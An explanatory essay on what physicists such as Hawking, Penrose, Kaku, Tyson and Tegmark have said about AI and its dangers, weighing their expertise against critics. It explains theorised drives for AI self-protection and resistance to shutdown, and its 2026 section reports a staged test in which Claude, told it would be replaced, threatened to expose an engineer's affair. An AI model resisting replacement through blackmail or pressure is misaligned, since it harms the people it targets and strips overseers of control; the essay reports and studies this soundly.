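# Physicists' public pronouncements on artificial intelligence and its dangers

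## What physicists have said about AI, and the terms needed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that require thought when people do them, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Computer scientists do most of the building, but for more than thirty years a few physicists, already famous for books and broadcasts about black holes and the universe, have told the public what computers can and cannot do. More recently, they have also discussed whether computers might destroy humanity. These physicists disagree with one another at least as much as they disagree with computer scientists.

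Five physicists have been especially prominent. Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge cosmologist who wrote *A Brief History of Time*, gave the most famous warning. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking* reports that he said in an interview that AI could end the human race, though he also spoke of the benefits of new technology. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* introduces him as ringing alarm bells. Roger Penrose, an Oxford mathematician and physicist who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on black holes, holds that humans have an understanding that no computer has. Michio Kaku, a string theorist and popular author, called chatbots "glorified tape recorders" in a television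 interview, as Hetzner (2023) reported in Fortune's *Top physicist says chatbots are just 'glorified tape recorders'*. Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist who directs the Hayden Planetarium in New York, closed the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* by saying that nobody should build an AI that surpasses human intelligence. At an earlier conference, according to InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt*, he had dismissed the idea of AI overlords.

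### Basic terms

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Numbers go in (the brightness of each point in a photograph, or a coded piece of text), pass through layers of simple units that multiply and add, and come out as an answer. Engineers show the network examples, measure how far off its answers are, and have a program shift every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. They repeat this many times rather than setting the weights by hand. Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia University, described ChatGPT in much this way at the Asimov debate, as an equation that maps a question to an output.

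ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told the same audience that next-word prediction is literally what such a system does. That is an accurate description of the first stage of training, but it leaves open what a network has to learn in order to predict well, which is the subject of much of the disagreement over chatbots.

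Superintelligence means an AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every mental task. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of such an AI. On Tyson's panel, he used nearly the same definition and added that no such system existed yet. Schmidt defined it more strictly, as an intelligence greater than the sum of what humans can do. A machine could meet Soares's definition well before it met Schmidt's, so two people who give different dates for superintelligence may not be disagreeing.

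An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The latter includes futures in which people survive but can never regain control of what happens to them.

The last term, epistemic trespassing, comes from philosophy and means passing judgment on questions in a field where one lacks the relevant expertise. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, says expertise requires enough of the field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Fame and job titles do not count as expertise. A trespasser may still be right, but only by luck. Ballantyne objects to holding confident opinions on questions outside one's field, but not to investigating them. One of his opening examples is Tyson, who has called philosophy useless. Trespassing is a milder charge than fraud. *Pseudoexpertise*, a paper on people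 who falsely pass for experts, illustrates the difference with Tyson, who comments on philosophy without claiming to be an expert in it.

### Four kinds of claim

A physicist who talks about AI may be saying what machines can never do, what current systems do, when new capabilities will arrive, or what society should do. These claims need quite different evidence, and someone well placed to judge one may not be able to judge another well, but listeners tend to hear them all as one opinion for or against AI.

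Penrose said in a 2012 University of Oxford podcast that no computation, however complicated, would evoke consciousness. Tests on an actual computer cannot establish this, because a better computer may come along next year. He needs an argument that covers every possible program, and he says his reasons come mainly from mathematical logic. Logicians can check that part, but applying a theorem about computation to people also requires a premise about how people think, which has to come from psychology and the philosophy of mind. Penrose allows that somebody might one day build a conscious device out of inanimate materials, though it would not be a computer in today's sense of the word. He was still arguing that consciousness goes beyond computable physics in a 2024 conversation, which the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI) has posted as *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*.

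Kaku's tape-recorder remark is about what present systems do, and logic is little help in judging it. Testing it requires giving a system tasks whose answers it cannot have copied. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes such an observation in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023). He says that GPT-3, an early large language model, could write simple Python programs for new situations, and that these programs would not be found on GitHub, where programmers share code. The people who build and measure the models are best equipped to judge such claims. The claims also go out of date quickly. Kaku was speaking in August 2023, and even a correct verdict on that summer's chatbots would tell us little about those of 2026.

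The evidence for claims about when capabilities will arrive consists of trends in computing power, data, money and methods, together with the forecaster's past record. Tyson said in March 2026 that AI would be much more a part of our lives by 2030. His prediction has a date, but it is hard to imagine an outcome that would prove it wrong. Kaku's prediction that quantum computers will change the course of history has no date in Hetzner's account. Amodei made a forecast that can be checked. In September 2023, when the most expensive models cost about $100 million, he expected models costing on the order of $1 billion the next year and several billion, perhaps ten, in 2025. This kind of forecasting doesn't require training in physics, though physicists have a lot of practice in extrapolating from measurements and saying how far they trust the result.

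Tyson's call for a treaty is a claim about what society should do, and even a perfect knowledge of how AI works would not settle it. That also requires weighing the medicines and conveniences people would give up against the danger they would avoid, and knowing whether governments could enforce a ban. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives a parallel from the pandemic: an expert on the evolution of viruses will typically lack the competence to judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. Tyson argued that fear of mutual destruction brought the nuclear powers to the negotiating table, and that a shared fear of superintelligence could do the same. A historian of arms control is better placed than an astrophysicist to judge whether that is what happened. Tyson does have some policy experience. He and Schmidt served together on the Defense Innovation Board,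 a panel advising the Pentagon, which drew up guidelines on AI in lethal decisions that the Pentagon then adopted. Tegmark has defended a ban in a debate with the policy writer Dean Ball, carried in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, which covered regulation, legal liability and the risks of one country banning the technology alone.

Hawking's warning does not fit neatly under any of these headings. It assumes that machines can surpass people, which Penrose would dispute, and that people might then lose control of them, which depends partly on engineering and partly on politics. Ballantyne uses the term "hybridized" for such questions, which take evidence or skills from two or more fields to answer. His example is the extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. If the danger from AI is a hybridized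 question, computer scientists can trespass on it too. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) draws that conclusion about AI researchers who make assertions about AI safety, because people skilled at building a system may not know how it could go wrong.

### Two views of the physicists' standing

Brubaker (2025) writes in *How Physics Made Modern AI Possible*, a newsletter for Quanta Magazine, that physicists are notorious for barging into other sciences with big ideas that don't always work out. He adds that their insights sometimes prove revolutionary, perhaps nowhere more than in AI.

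The case in physicists' favour starts from their training, which teaches them to study any system with many parts by measuring it, looking for a simple law, and discarding the details that make no difference. Penrose's work on black holes shows how much detail can be discarded. *Roger Penrose's singular mind* (Fink, 2020) describes how he proved that a collapsing star must end in a singularity, a point of infinite density, without following the collapse in detail. He needed only the existence of a "trapped surface", on which all light rays converge. If neural networks also obey simple laws, someone good at finding such laws may see where AI is heading before a specialist who knows every component.

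Jared Kaplan, who spent the first fifteen years of his career as a theoretical physicist according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*, helped discover the scaling laws of language models, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or computing power. In his 2025 talk *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, he credited physicists' training in looking at the big picture and asking "really dumb things". Amodei also argues that biology has accumulated so much knowledge that someone with six months in the field is unlikely to do groundbreaking work, whereas AI is so young and fast-moving that a gifted generalist can often outperform people with years of experience. Prior knowledge, he adds, may even get in the way. Four of Anthropic's first seven co-founders had physics backgrounds, and the company went on to hire more physicists. Amodei says that its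 statistics support this policy, though he gives no figures. The Institute of Physics' *Physics and AI* (2025) makes a more modest case, that physics research can contribute to topics including explainability (working out why a model gave the answer it did) and evaluation.

This is good evidence about physicists who go to work on AI, since they bring their skills and then learn the evidence over months and years. It gives much less support to a physicist who has only read about chatbots. The analogy with black holes is also incomplete, because Penrose could reason from Einstein's equations, and nobody has equally well-established equations relating a network's error on text to its effects on the world.

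Critics argue that most people cannot assess a claim about neural networks, so they go by the reputation of the person making it. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) describes how credentials and past successes build up a general authority that audiences carry over from one subject to another. It also describes how incentives make this worse, because the media want a judgment at once, experts who admit to being out of their depth suffer professionally, and confident ones earn approval even when they are wrong. The usual example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes, who put his reputation behind huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Medical researchers tested the therapy and found that it did not work as he said. Critics of Hawking's warning about AI argue that nothing in the theory of black holes bears on whether people could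 control a superintelligence, so his fame brought the warning listeners but no additional evidence. In *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford pointed out that none of the very prominent public figures who had spoken about the dangers of AI, Hawking among them, was an actual AI expert.

A physicist can answer that his skills transfer. Ballantyne expects this to be one of the most common defences and thinks that trespassers can rarely justify it. Skills do transfer when the new problem resembles the old one. In an experiment that psychologists ran in 1908 and repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the depth changed. The results are discouraging when the problems are less alike, and Ballantyne considers astrophysics and the philosophy of mind very different. People also apply skills where they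 don't fit. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters worked out a number. So a physicist who uses this defence needs a track record in the new field, or some reason to think that its problems have the same underlying structure as those in his own. Even if his skills do transfer, he still lacks the new field's evidence.

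Ballantyne's rule has critics. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who gets to draw the boundaries of expertise, a fair question about a subject as new as AI risk. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, found that some were troubled by colleagues who cross into other subjects without saying so, since lay listeners cannot see the boundary. Others thought that scientific training lets a person speak about neighbouring fields with less authority than a specialist but much more than a layperson. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers can appeal to relevant skills and evidence more often than philosophers have recognised. They add that trespassers must know whom to defer to and take the field's opinions and debates very seriously. This condition is demanding, but an outsider can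 check it by seeing whether a physicist who talks about AI has engaged with the people who study it.

The favourable view looks strongest when the claim is about a measurable trend or the behaviour of a working system, because physicists can apply their methods to these. It is weakest when the claim is about treaties and bans.

### Commentators and practitioners

Hawking, Penrose, Kaku and Tyson spoke about AI from outside the field, while Amodei and Kaplan work in it. Amodei studied physics as an undergraduate and neuroscience in graduate school, then worked on AI at Baidu, Google and OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic. Kaplan is the company's chief science officer. Both acquired the expertise they lacked, as Ballantyne recommends to trespassers. Tegmark is somewhere between the two groups, because he campaigns in public but his research at MIT has moved from cosmology to machine learning.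 Recent physics graduates were also using AI in their jobs and helping to build it, according to an American Institute of Physics survey described in APS News' *AIP report* (2025).

Practitioners know the systems better than outsiders do, but they also have more to gain from them. Anthropic sells AI, so its founders have a stake in what they say about how fast the technology will advance and how governments should regulate it. Outsiders usually have less at stake, but Tyson opened the Asimov debate by disclosing that he had joined a class action against Anthropic over pirated books, including about nine of his own.

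A Nobel Prize in Physics does not show which group a speaker belongs to. Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned about superintelligence and was mentioned at the same debate, received the physics prize in 2024 for work on neural networks. He has spent his career in AI research, so his warnings are about his own field.

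## Hawking's warning that AI could end humanity

### The statements, 2014 to 2018

Hawking warned about AI many times in the last four years of his life, and he usually named its benefits too. He began in the spring of 2014, writing with the physicists Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The four published an op-ed in the Huffington Post in April, according to Live Science, and an article in the Independent in May, while the science-fiction film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. In the Independent they wrote that AI might help to eradicate war, disease and poverty, and that creating it would be the biggest event in human history but might also be the last, unless people learned how to avoid the risks.

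Armies, they warned, were already considering weapons that choose their own targets, and somewhat later AI might bring the economy both great wealth and great dislocation. They argued that AI's effects would depend at first on who controlled it, and in the long run on whether anyone could. They called for research because they saw little serious work on the problem outside a few non-profit institutes, and named four, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on that centre's advisory board (Moss 2014), so the article was partly an appeal for their own cause.

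Hawking's most famous sentence came that December, when the BBC asked him about the new software he used to speak, which predicted his next word. "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race," he said, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He called the primitive AI of the day very useful, but he feared a machine that matched or surpassed people, because it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate and humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not compete. The BBC quoted nothing from him about what such a machine would be trying to do, so readers could imagine that it would hate people.

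He corrected that impression in October 2015, in written answers to questions on Reddit, which Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher of AI asked how to respond to students who pictured the Terminator. Hawking answered that the real risk was competence, not malice. He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but drowns them by flooding a valley with an anthill in it. He also told readers not to trust anyone who was sure that human-level AI would or wouldn't arrive in their lifetimes.

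In November 2017 Hawking addressed 15,000 people by video at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. "I am an optimist," he said, according to Startup Reporter's *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote at Web Summit Opening Night* (2017), and he hoped that AI would help to end disease and poverty and undo some of the damage industry had done to nature. He also said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation if people failed to prepare. A week earlier he had told Wired that AI would eventually replace humans altogether, according to Detrick (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All*. His statement in the speech that we cannot know whether AI will infinitely help us, sideline us or destroy us closely resembles one that Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, made to the BBC in 2014, when it quoted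 him as someone less worried than Hawking.

Hawking died in March 2018, and *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out that October. His colleagues, family and estate had completed it, as Physics World's *Stephen Hawking's final book* explains. The chapter on AI, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, consists largely of passages from the earlier texts, with a few odd changes. The "great dislocation" of 2014 has become "great prosperity and equality", although Hawking had told Reddit that technology was driving ever-increasing inequality. Hawking was optimistic in Lisbon, but in the chapter he is "not so sure" that people can stay in charge of the technology. Since other people finished the book, these differences are weak evidence that his views had changed.

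Most headlines mentioned only the danger. The Independent headed its report on the BBC interview "AI could be the end of humanity". It headed its report on the Reddit answers with the claim that humans "will be like ants", though Hawking had asked people to make sure that they never were. The National's headline on the Lisbon speech focused on the "worst event", though its report quoted his optimism at length. Detrick's headline was an exception because it mentioned the end of poverty as well as the end of humanity.

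### The argument in four premises

Put together, Hawking's statements make an argument with four premises:

1. No law of physics rules out machines that compute better than human brains.
2. A machine that is better than people at designing AI could redesign itself, and each version would help to build a better one. This is recursive self-improvement.
3. Biological evolution is too slow for people to keep up.
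4. The machine's goals may differ from ours, and it would be very good at achieving them.

Hawking concluded that people could lose control of what happens to them and might die out. Even the claim that this could happen depends on two further assumptions that he left mostly unstated: that someone will build a machine capable of this, and that nobody will manage to correct it or switch it off in time.

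A physicist can say with authority that no physical law prevents machines from matching or surpassing human intelligence. The brain is made of ordinary matter, so matter can do whatever a brain does. It would also be surprising if evolution had found the best possible arrangement, since the brain had to be small enough for birth and run on the energy from food. But physical possibility is a weak condition, and a bridge across the Atlantic also meets it.

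In the 2018 book, Hawking reaches the same claim by a different and worse argument. He thought that there was no significant difference between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer computes. He also believed that evolution implies no qualitative difference between a worm's brain and a person's, so a computer could in principle emulate human intelligence. Neither step comes from physics. The first is an empirical claim about worms, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, had proposed a test of it four years earlier. He wanted to see a simulated worm brain produce all of the worm's behaviours before he would believe in simulating a human one. The second step is doubtful even as a general principle, because many small changes can add up to a difference in kind, as when water cools degree by degree and then freezes.

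It is undisputed that evolution is slow, so unaided human brains will not improve much in a century. But people have seldom relied on evolution to keep up. They use tools and institutions, and in the same chapter of his book Hawking looks forward to implants that connect the brain to the internet. Whether such aids would be enough depends on how fast the machines improve, so his warning depends mostly on his claims about AI's self-improvement and its goals.

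### Where the self-improvement argument came from

Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The British mathematician Irving John Good explained how this could happen, first in 1959 and then in a 1965 paper that Hawking and his co-authors cited in the Independent.

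Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". According to the quotations collected on organism.earth, Good held that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that somebody would do so in the twentieth century. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...", a condition that many quotations leave out. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted the condition in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* but thought that Good had not faced the most disturbing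 consequence. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

The weak point is the step from "better" to "explosion". Good's definition guarantees that the machine can out-design people, but not how much better each new machine will be or how long it will take to build, and an explosion depends on both. Suppose the first redesign improves a machine's ability by 50%, the next by 25%, the next by 12.5%, and so on. The machine never reaches even two and a half times its original ability. Now suppose that every redesign brings 50%, and that the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten redesigns then fit into just under two years and multiply ability by about 58. Both are cases of recursive self-improvement, and we can't tell by logic alone which is closer to the truth. The Conversation quotes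 Ray Solomonoff, another pioneer of AI, who said in 1967 that he felt the change would be sudden, with perhaps a month between no serious machine intelligence and a great deal of it.

### Why a machine's goals might conflict with ours

Hawking credited this part of the argument to the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still do harm, because almost any goal gives a sufficiently advanced system reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and stop people from changing its goal. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

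The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, developed the idea into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. One of his examples is an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi. It has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since that would end the calculation, and a reason to acquire more computers, since they would let it calculate more digits. It need not fear death or dislike anyone to do either, and Hawking made the same point with his example of the ants.

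Russell, the only AI researcher among the four people who wrote the Independent article, described the danger as an engineering problem. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe later wrote that the risk lies in deploying a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, with unpredictable and possibly irreversible results. They traced this worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who stated it in 1960.

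Bostrom was careful to say that orthogonality is about which minds are logically possible, so it doesn't establish how likely engineers are to build a dangerous one. Omohundro's "unless" allows for a design that removes the drives. Philosophers have also questioned the reasoning. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument depends on an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that account has to be supplied. The theses do rebut the idea that a machine would have to become evil before it became dangerous. Hawking weakened his own case on this point when he said at the 2016 launch of a Cambridge research centre that AI could develop "a will of its own", which was the idea his critics found incredible.

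### What AI researchers objected to

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, answered Hawking within days of the BBC interview. The Dragon's Tales' *TIme to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) reproduces much of his essay. He argued that the fear confuses intelligence with autonomy. His examples were a calculator, which does not start making its own calculations, and Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but had no wish to move on to *Wheel of Fortune*. He granted that some programs, such as computer viruses, do act on their own, but said they are not intelligent.

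Etzioni was right to separate intelligence from autonomy, but people have good commercial reasons to combine them. An assistant that can book a whole trip is worth more than one that has to ask at every step, so companies now sell agents, AI systems that take a goal from the user and choose the steps themselves. Bostrom's reasoning applies to such a system even if it doesn't invent its own goals, because the user has given it one.

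Brooks made a related objection in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). The machine learning of the day could sort pictures into cats and non-cats, he wrote, but this gave a machine no intent and no understanding of what a cat is. iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner finds its way around furniture and circles over a dirty patch until it is clean, but it doesn't know that houses or people exist. To set out to harm us, an AI would need intent, an understanding of human motives, and hands more capable than ours. Brooks thought each of these was much harder than landing an aircraft on a branch, which engineers had only just managed after a century of flight.

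Hawking's ant analogy shows that AI would not need to intend harm, since indifference would be enough. The other two requirements are more plausible, because a machine that cannot understand people will not outwit them. Brooks's timetable for understanding looks far too slow. He hoped that, with spectacular luck, AI would have the intentionality of a lizard by the 2040s, but chatbots can already discuss people's motives in detail. His point about hands has held up better. In November 2026, Robohub reported that the latest AI100 report, part of a long-running study of the field, lists AI with a physical body among the open grand challenges. However, a system that works through computers and people who follow its instructions might not need hands for a long time.

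Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, objected mainly that there was no "realistic path" from the systems he was building to the ones Hawking feared, according to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. His technical reason, he told Fortune (2015), was that nearly all useful AI relied on supervised learning, in which each training example pairs an input with the correct output, such as a photograph with the name of what is in it. Humans learn in many other ways, and Ng thought researchers had not yet found the right ideas for those. He compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2017 he said AI could take hundreds or even thousands of years to become sentient, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

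Ng described the methods of 2015 accurately but underestimated what they could do. Predicting the next word is also a mapping from X to Y, where the input is the text so far, the output is the following word, and the correct outputs come from the text itself. Large language models grew out of that seemingly narrow task. None of Hawking's four premises requires a machine to be sentient.

All three critics thought the danger was remote. Etzioni, the most confident, wrote that the emergence of full AI within 25 years was far less likely than an asteroid strike that would annihilate us. The last asteroid to cause a mass extinction hit the Earth about 66 million years ago, which suggests a chance of roughly one in 2.6 million in any 25-year period. No evidence about AI could have justified odds that long. To show how far AI had to go, he mentioned that software could not pass a fourth-grade science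 test, according to UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), though today's chatbots pass far harder ones. Three quarters of the AI researchers he surveyed in 2016 expected superintelligence at some point, 67.5% in more than 25 years and about 7.5% sooner.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dafoe and Russell replied that a distant risk may still be worth preparing for. Russell was worried even though he was one of those who had answered "more than 25 years". If distant risks could be ignored, they wrote, we should ignore climate change too. They also recalled that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a reason to doubt confident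 forecasts by famous physicists as well as by Hawking's critics, since Rutherford was a famous physicist speaking about his own field. Brooks cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI in which experts did no better than anyone else, and concluded that nobody knows when it will come. Hawking said the same on Reddit. The conclusion is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with Brooks's own estimate of centuries.

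Two other objections were weaker. Charlie Ortiz, who led AI research at the software company Nuance, told Live Science that people have become kinder as they have become more intelligent, and he hoped that machines would too. This assumes that machines resemble us, and critics usually accused Hawking of the same mistake. Etzioni warned that fear might prevent advances that would save lives. Dafoe and Russell answered that an engineer can study how a reactor might melt down and still recognize that electricity is useful. But they were defending research into the risks, and Etzioni's warning is a stronger objection to a ban.

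### Self-improvement and misbehaving agents by 2026

When Hawking gave his interviews, nobody could observe an AI doing much AI research or an agent capable enough to misbehave in ways worth studying. By 2026, AI companies were measuring how much of their research AI did and had published cases of agents acting against their instructions.

AI now helps to design AI, as Good predicted, and much sooner than Ng or Brooks expected. Hawking's warning concerned a later stage, when AI can improve itself "without human help". Until then, AI could do a large share of the work without speeding up research by much. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go twice as fast. If AI did 90% instantly, research would go ten times as fast, with the remaining 10% limiting the pace. Even with no people involved, getting chips and training a new model would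 still take time. Companies have also been spending more on computing every year, so faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause. To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure how much each generation of AI adds to the next one's ability, with computing power held fixed, and whether that amount is growing or shrinking.

The evidence about goals is harder to interpret. In a staged test that Anthropic described in 2025, its model Claude played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In many runs, Claude threatened to expose him unless he dropped the plan. Nobody had programmed it to value its survival, so this looks like the drive to self-protection that Omohundro predicted. Claude may instead have been imitating fiction. Fortune reported in May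 2026 that Elon Musk had accepted some of the blame for Claude's having learned blackmail from "evil" AI stories online. Developers can address imitation by changing the training data. That will not help much if the model has worked out that it cannot finish a task once it is replaced, and in that case more capable models should resort to blackmail more often.

On either explanation, a system built to be helpful did something its makers did not want, which no calculator has ever done. But we cannot tell from published cases how common such behaviour is. Companies report what they notice, usually without saying how many ordinary runs went well, and staged tests show what a model does when researchers deliberately tempt it. In each published case, people also found out what the agent had done. That is mildly reassuring about agents that their developers can still follow, but Hawking was worried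 about machines too capable for anyone to follow.

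## Physicists who campaign for limits on AI: Tegmark, Aguirre and Tyson

Hawking mostly asked for research into the dangers of AI. Tegmark, who wrote the 2014 article with him, now wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. So does Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and now runs it. In March 2026 Tyson, who had never been part of their campaign, called for a treaty with the same aim.

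### Tegmark's case in *Life 3.0*

Tegmark explained his view at length in a popular book of 2017. Its title refers to three stages of life, which expanding.mind's *Life 3.0* outlines. Tegmark calls bacteria Life 1.0, because evolution gives them both their bodies (hardware) and their behaviour (software). People are Life 2.0, because they can learn new software, such as a language or a trade, but are stuck with roughly the bodies they were born with. Life 3.0 would redesign both its hardware and its software, and an advanced AI could be the first example.

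The book's main argument from physics is for substrate independence, the thesis that a mind depends on the pattern of information processing and not on the material that carries it. An abacus and a pocket calculator, for example, give the same answer to the same sum because both go through equivalent steps, though beads and transistors have little in common. Tegmark extends this to memory and learning. He argues that any material with enough stable states can store information, and that if a brain is a physical system that processes information, a machine could do the same processing. In a late-2025 debate, which the podcaster Liron Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he said that machines that don't need us are possible unless human brains contain some "secret sauce" that nobody can build into a machine.

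Substrate independence is more secure as a claim about what a mind can do than about what it feels, and Penrose rejects it for understanding too. Tegmark's warning depends only on the claim about abilities, since a machine could run a robot factory without feeling anything. Like Hawking's first premise, though, substrate independence establishes only that such machines are possible. A large enough crowd of clerks with abacuses could in principle run a language model, but they would be too slow for it to be useful.

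Tegmark describes a superintelligence as a new species. In an October 2026 interview, reported in InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026), he defined a species as something that can preserve its complexity and copy itself, and said that AI can obviously copy itself. This definition is too broad, because a computer virus comes close to meeting it. Living species also inherit a drive to survive from evolution, and people dispute whether an AI would acquire one. Tegmark's example is better, and resembles Hawking's anthill analogy except that the people resist. If robots ran the planet and decided to cover California with data centres, people trying to save their houses would be in the way, and a conflict would follow even though the robots had never hated anyone.

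Critics could fairly call Tegmark an outsider to AI in 2014, but that is much harder now. Shapira introduced him as having focused his research on AI for eight years, and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) describes him as an AI researcher as well as a professor of physics. He has also worked with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and others on a way to score AI systems against the full range of human mental abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. By Ballantyne's standard, he has both evidence and skill when he talks about what neural networks do.

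His campaign is mostly about law and government, though, where he is still an outsider. In the debate he said that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had left over a hundred thousand American babies without arms or legs. The drug actually harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, and very few in the United States, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve it. A historian of drug regulation would not have made this mistake, though the true story is a better argument for testing products before sale than his version.

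### The institute's campaign, 2023 to 2026

The institute's first big success with the public was an open letter in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. It called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to the letter, AI laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". More than 33,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, an early backer of the institute, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no leading laboratory paused.

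Aguirre proposed more permanent limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). He argued that the kind of superhuman AI that companies are pursuing would be inherently uncontrollable because we could neither understand nor predict it. He wanted governments to track the computing power used in large AI systems, hold developers liable for harm, and require safety guarantees before anyone builds the most dangerous systems. Less powerful or more specialised systems would face lighter rules.

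Computing power is a sensible thing to regulate because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which inspectors can find. But programmers keep learning to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed limit allows more capable systems every year. Aguirre's argument about control is also too hasty, because managers often control experts whose work they cannot follow, by checking results and having one expert review another. We don't know whether such checks would work on a superintelligence, and we can't settle the question from the definition of the word.

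On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the institute later reported almost 65,000 signatures.

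The signatories had little else in common. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists both Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included Prince Harry; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The AI researchers included Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. Of the five Nobel laureates among the first signatories, three hold the physics prize: Hinton, Wilczek (another of Hawking's co-authors in 2014) and the astrophysicist John Mather.

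The signatories disagreed about what the statement meant. Russell said it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Either reading is possible, depending on how hard the conditions are to meet. The statement would work like a safety standard if researchers could agree in five years that they knew how to control a superintelligence, but it would amount to a permanent ban if they never agreed. It also leaves open who would count the scientists or measure the public's support. Tegmark has said that the vagueness was deliberate, and that the aim was to create political will first and leave the drafting of laws to experts.

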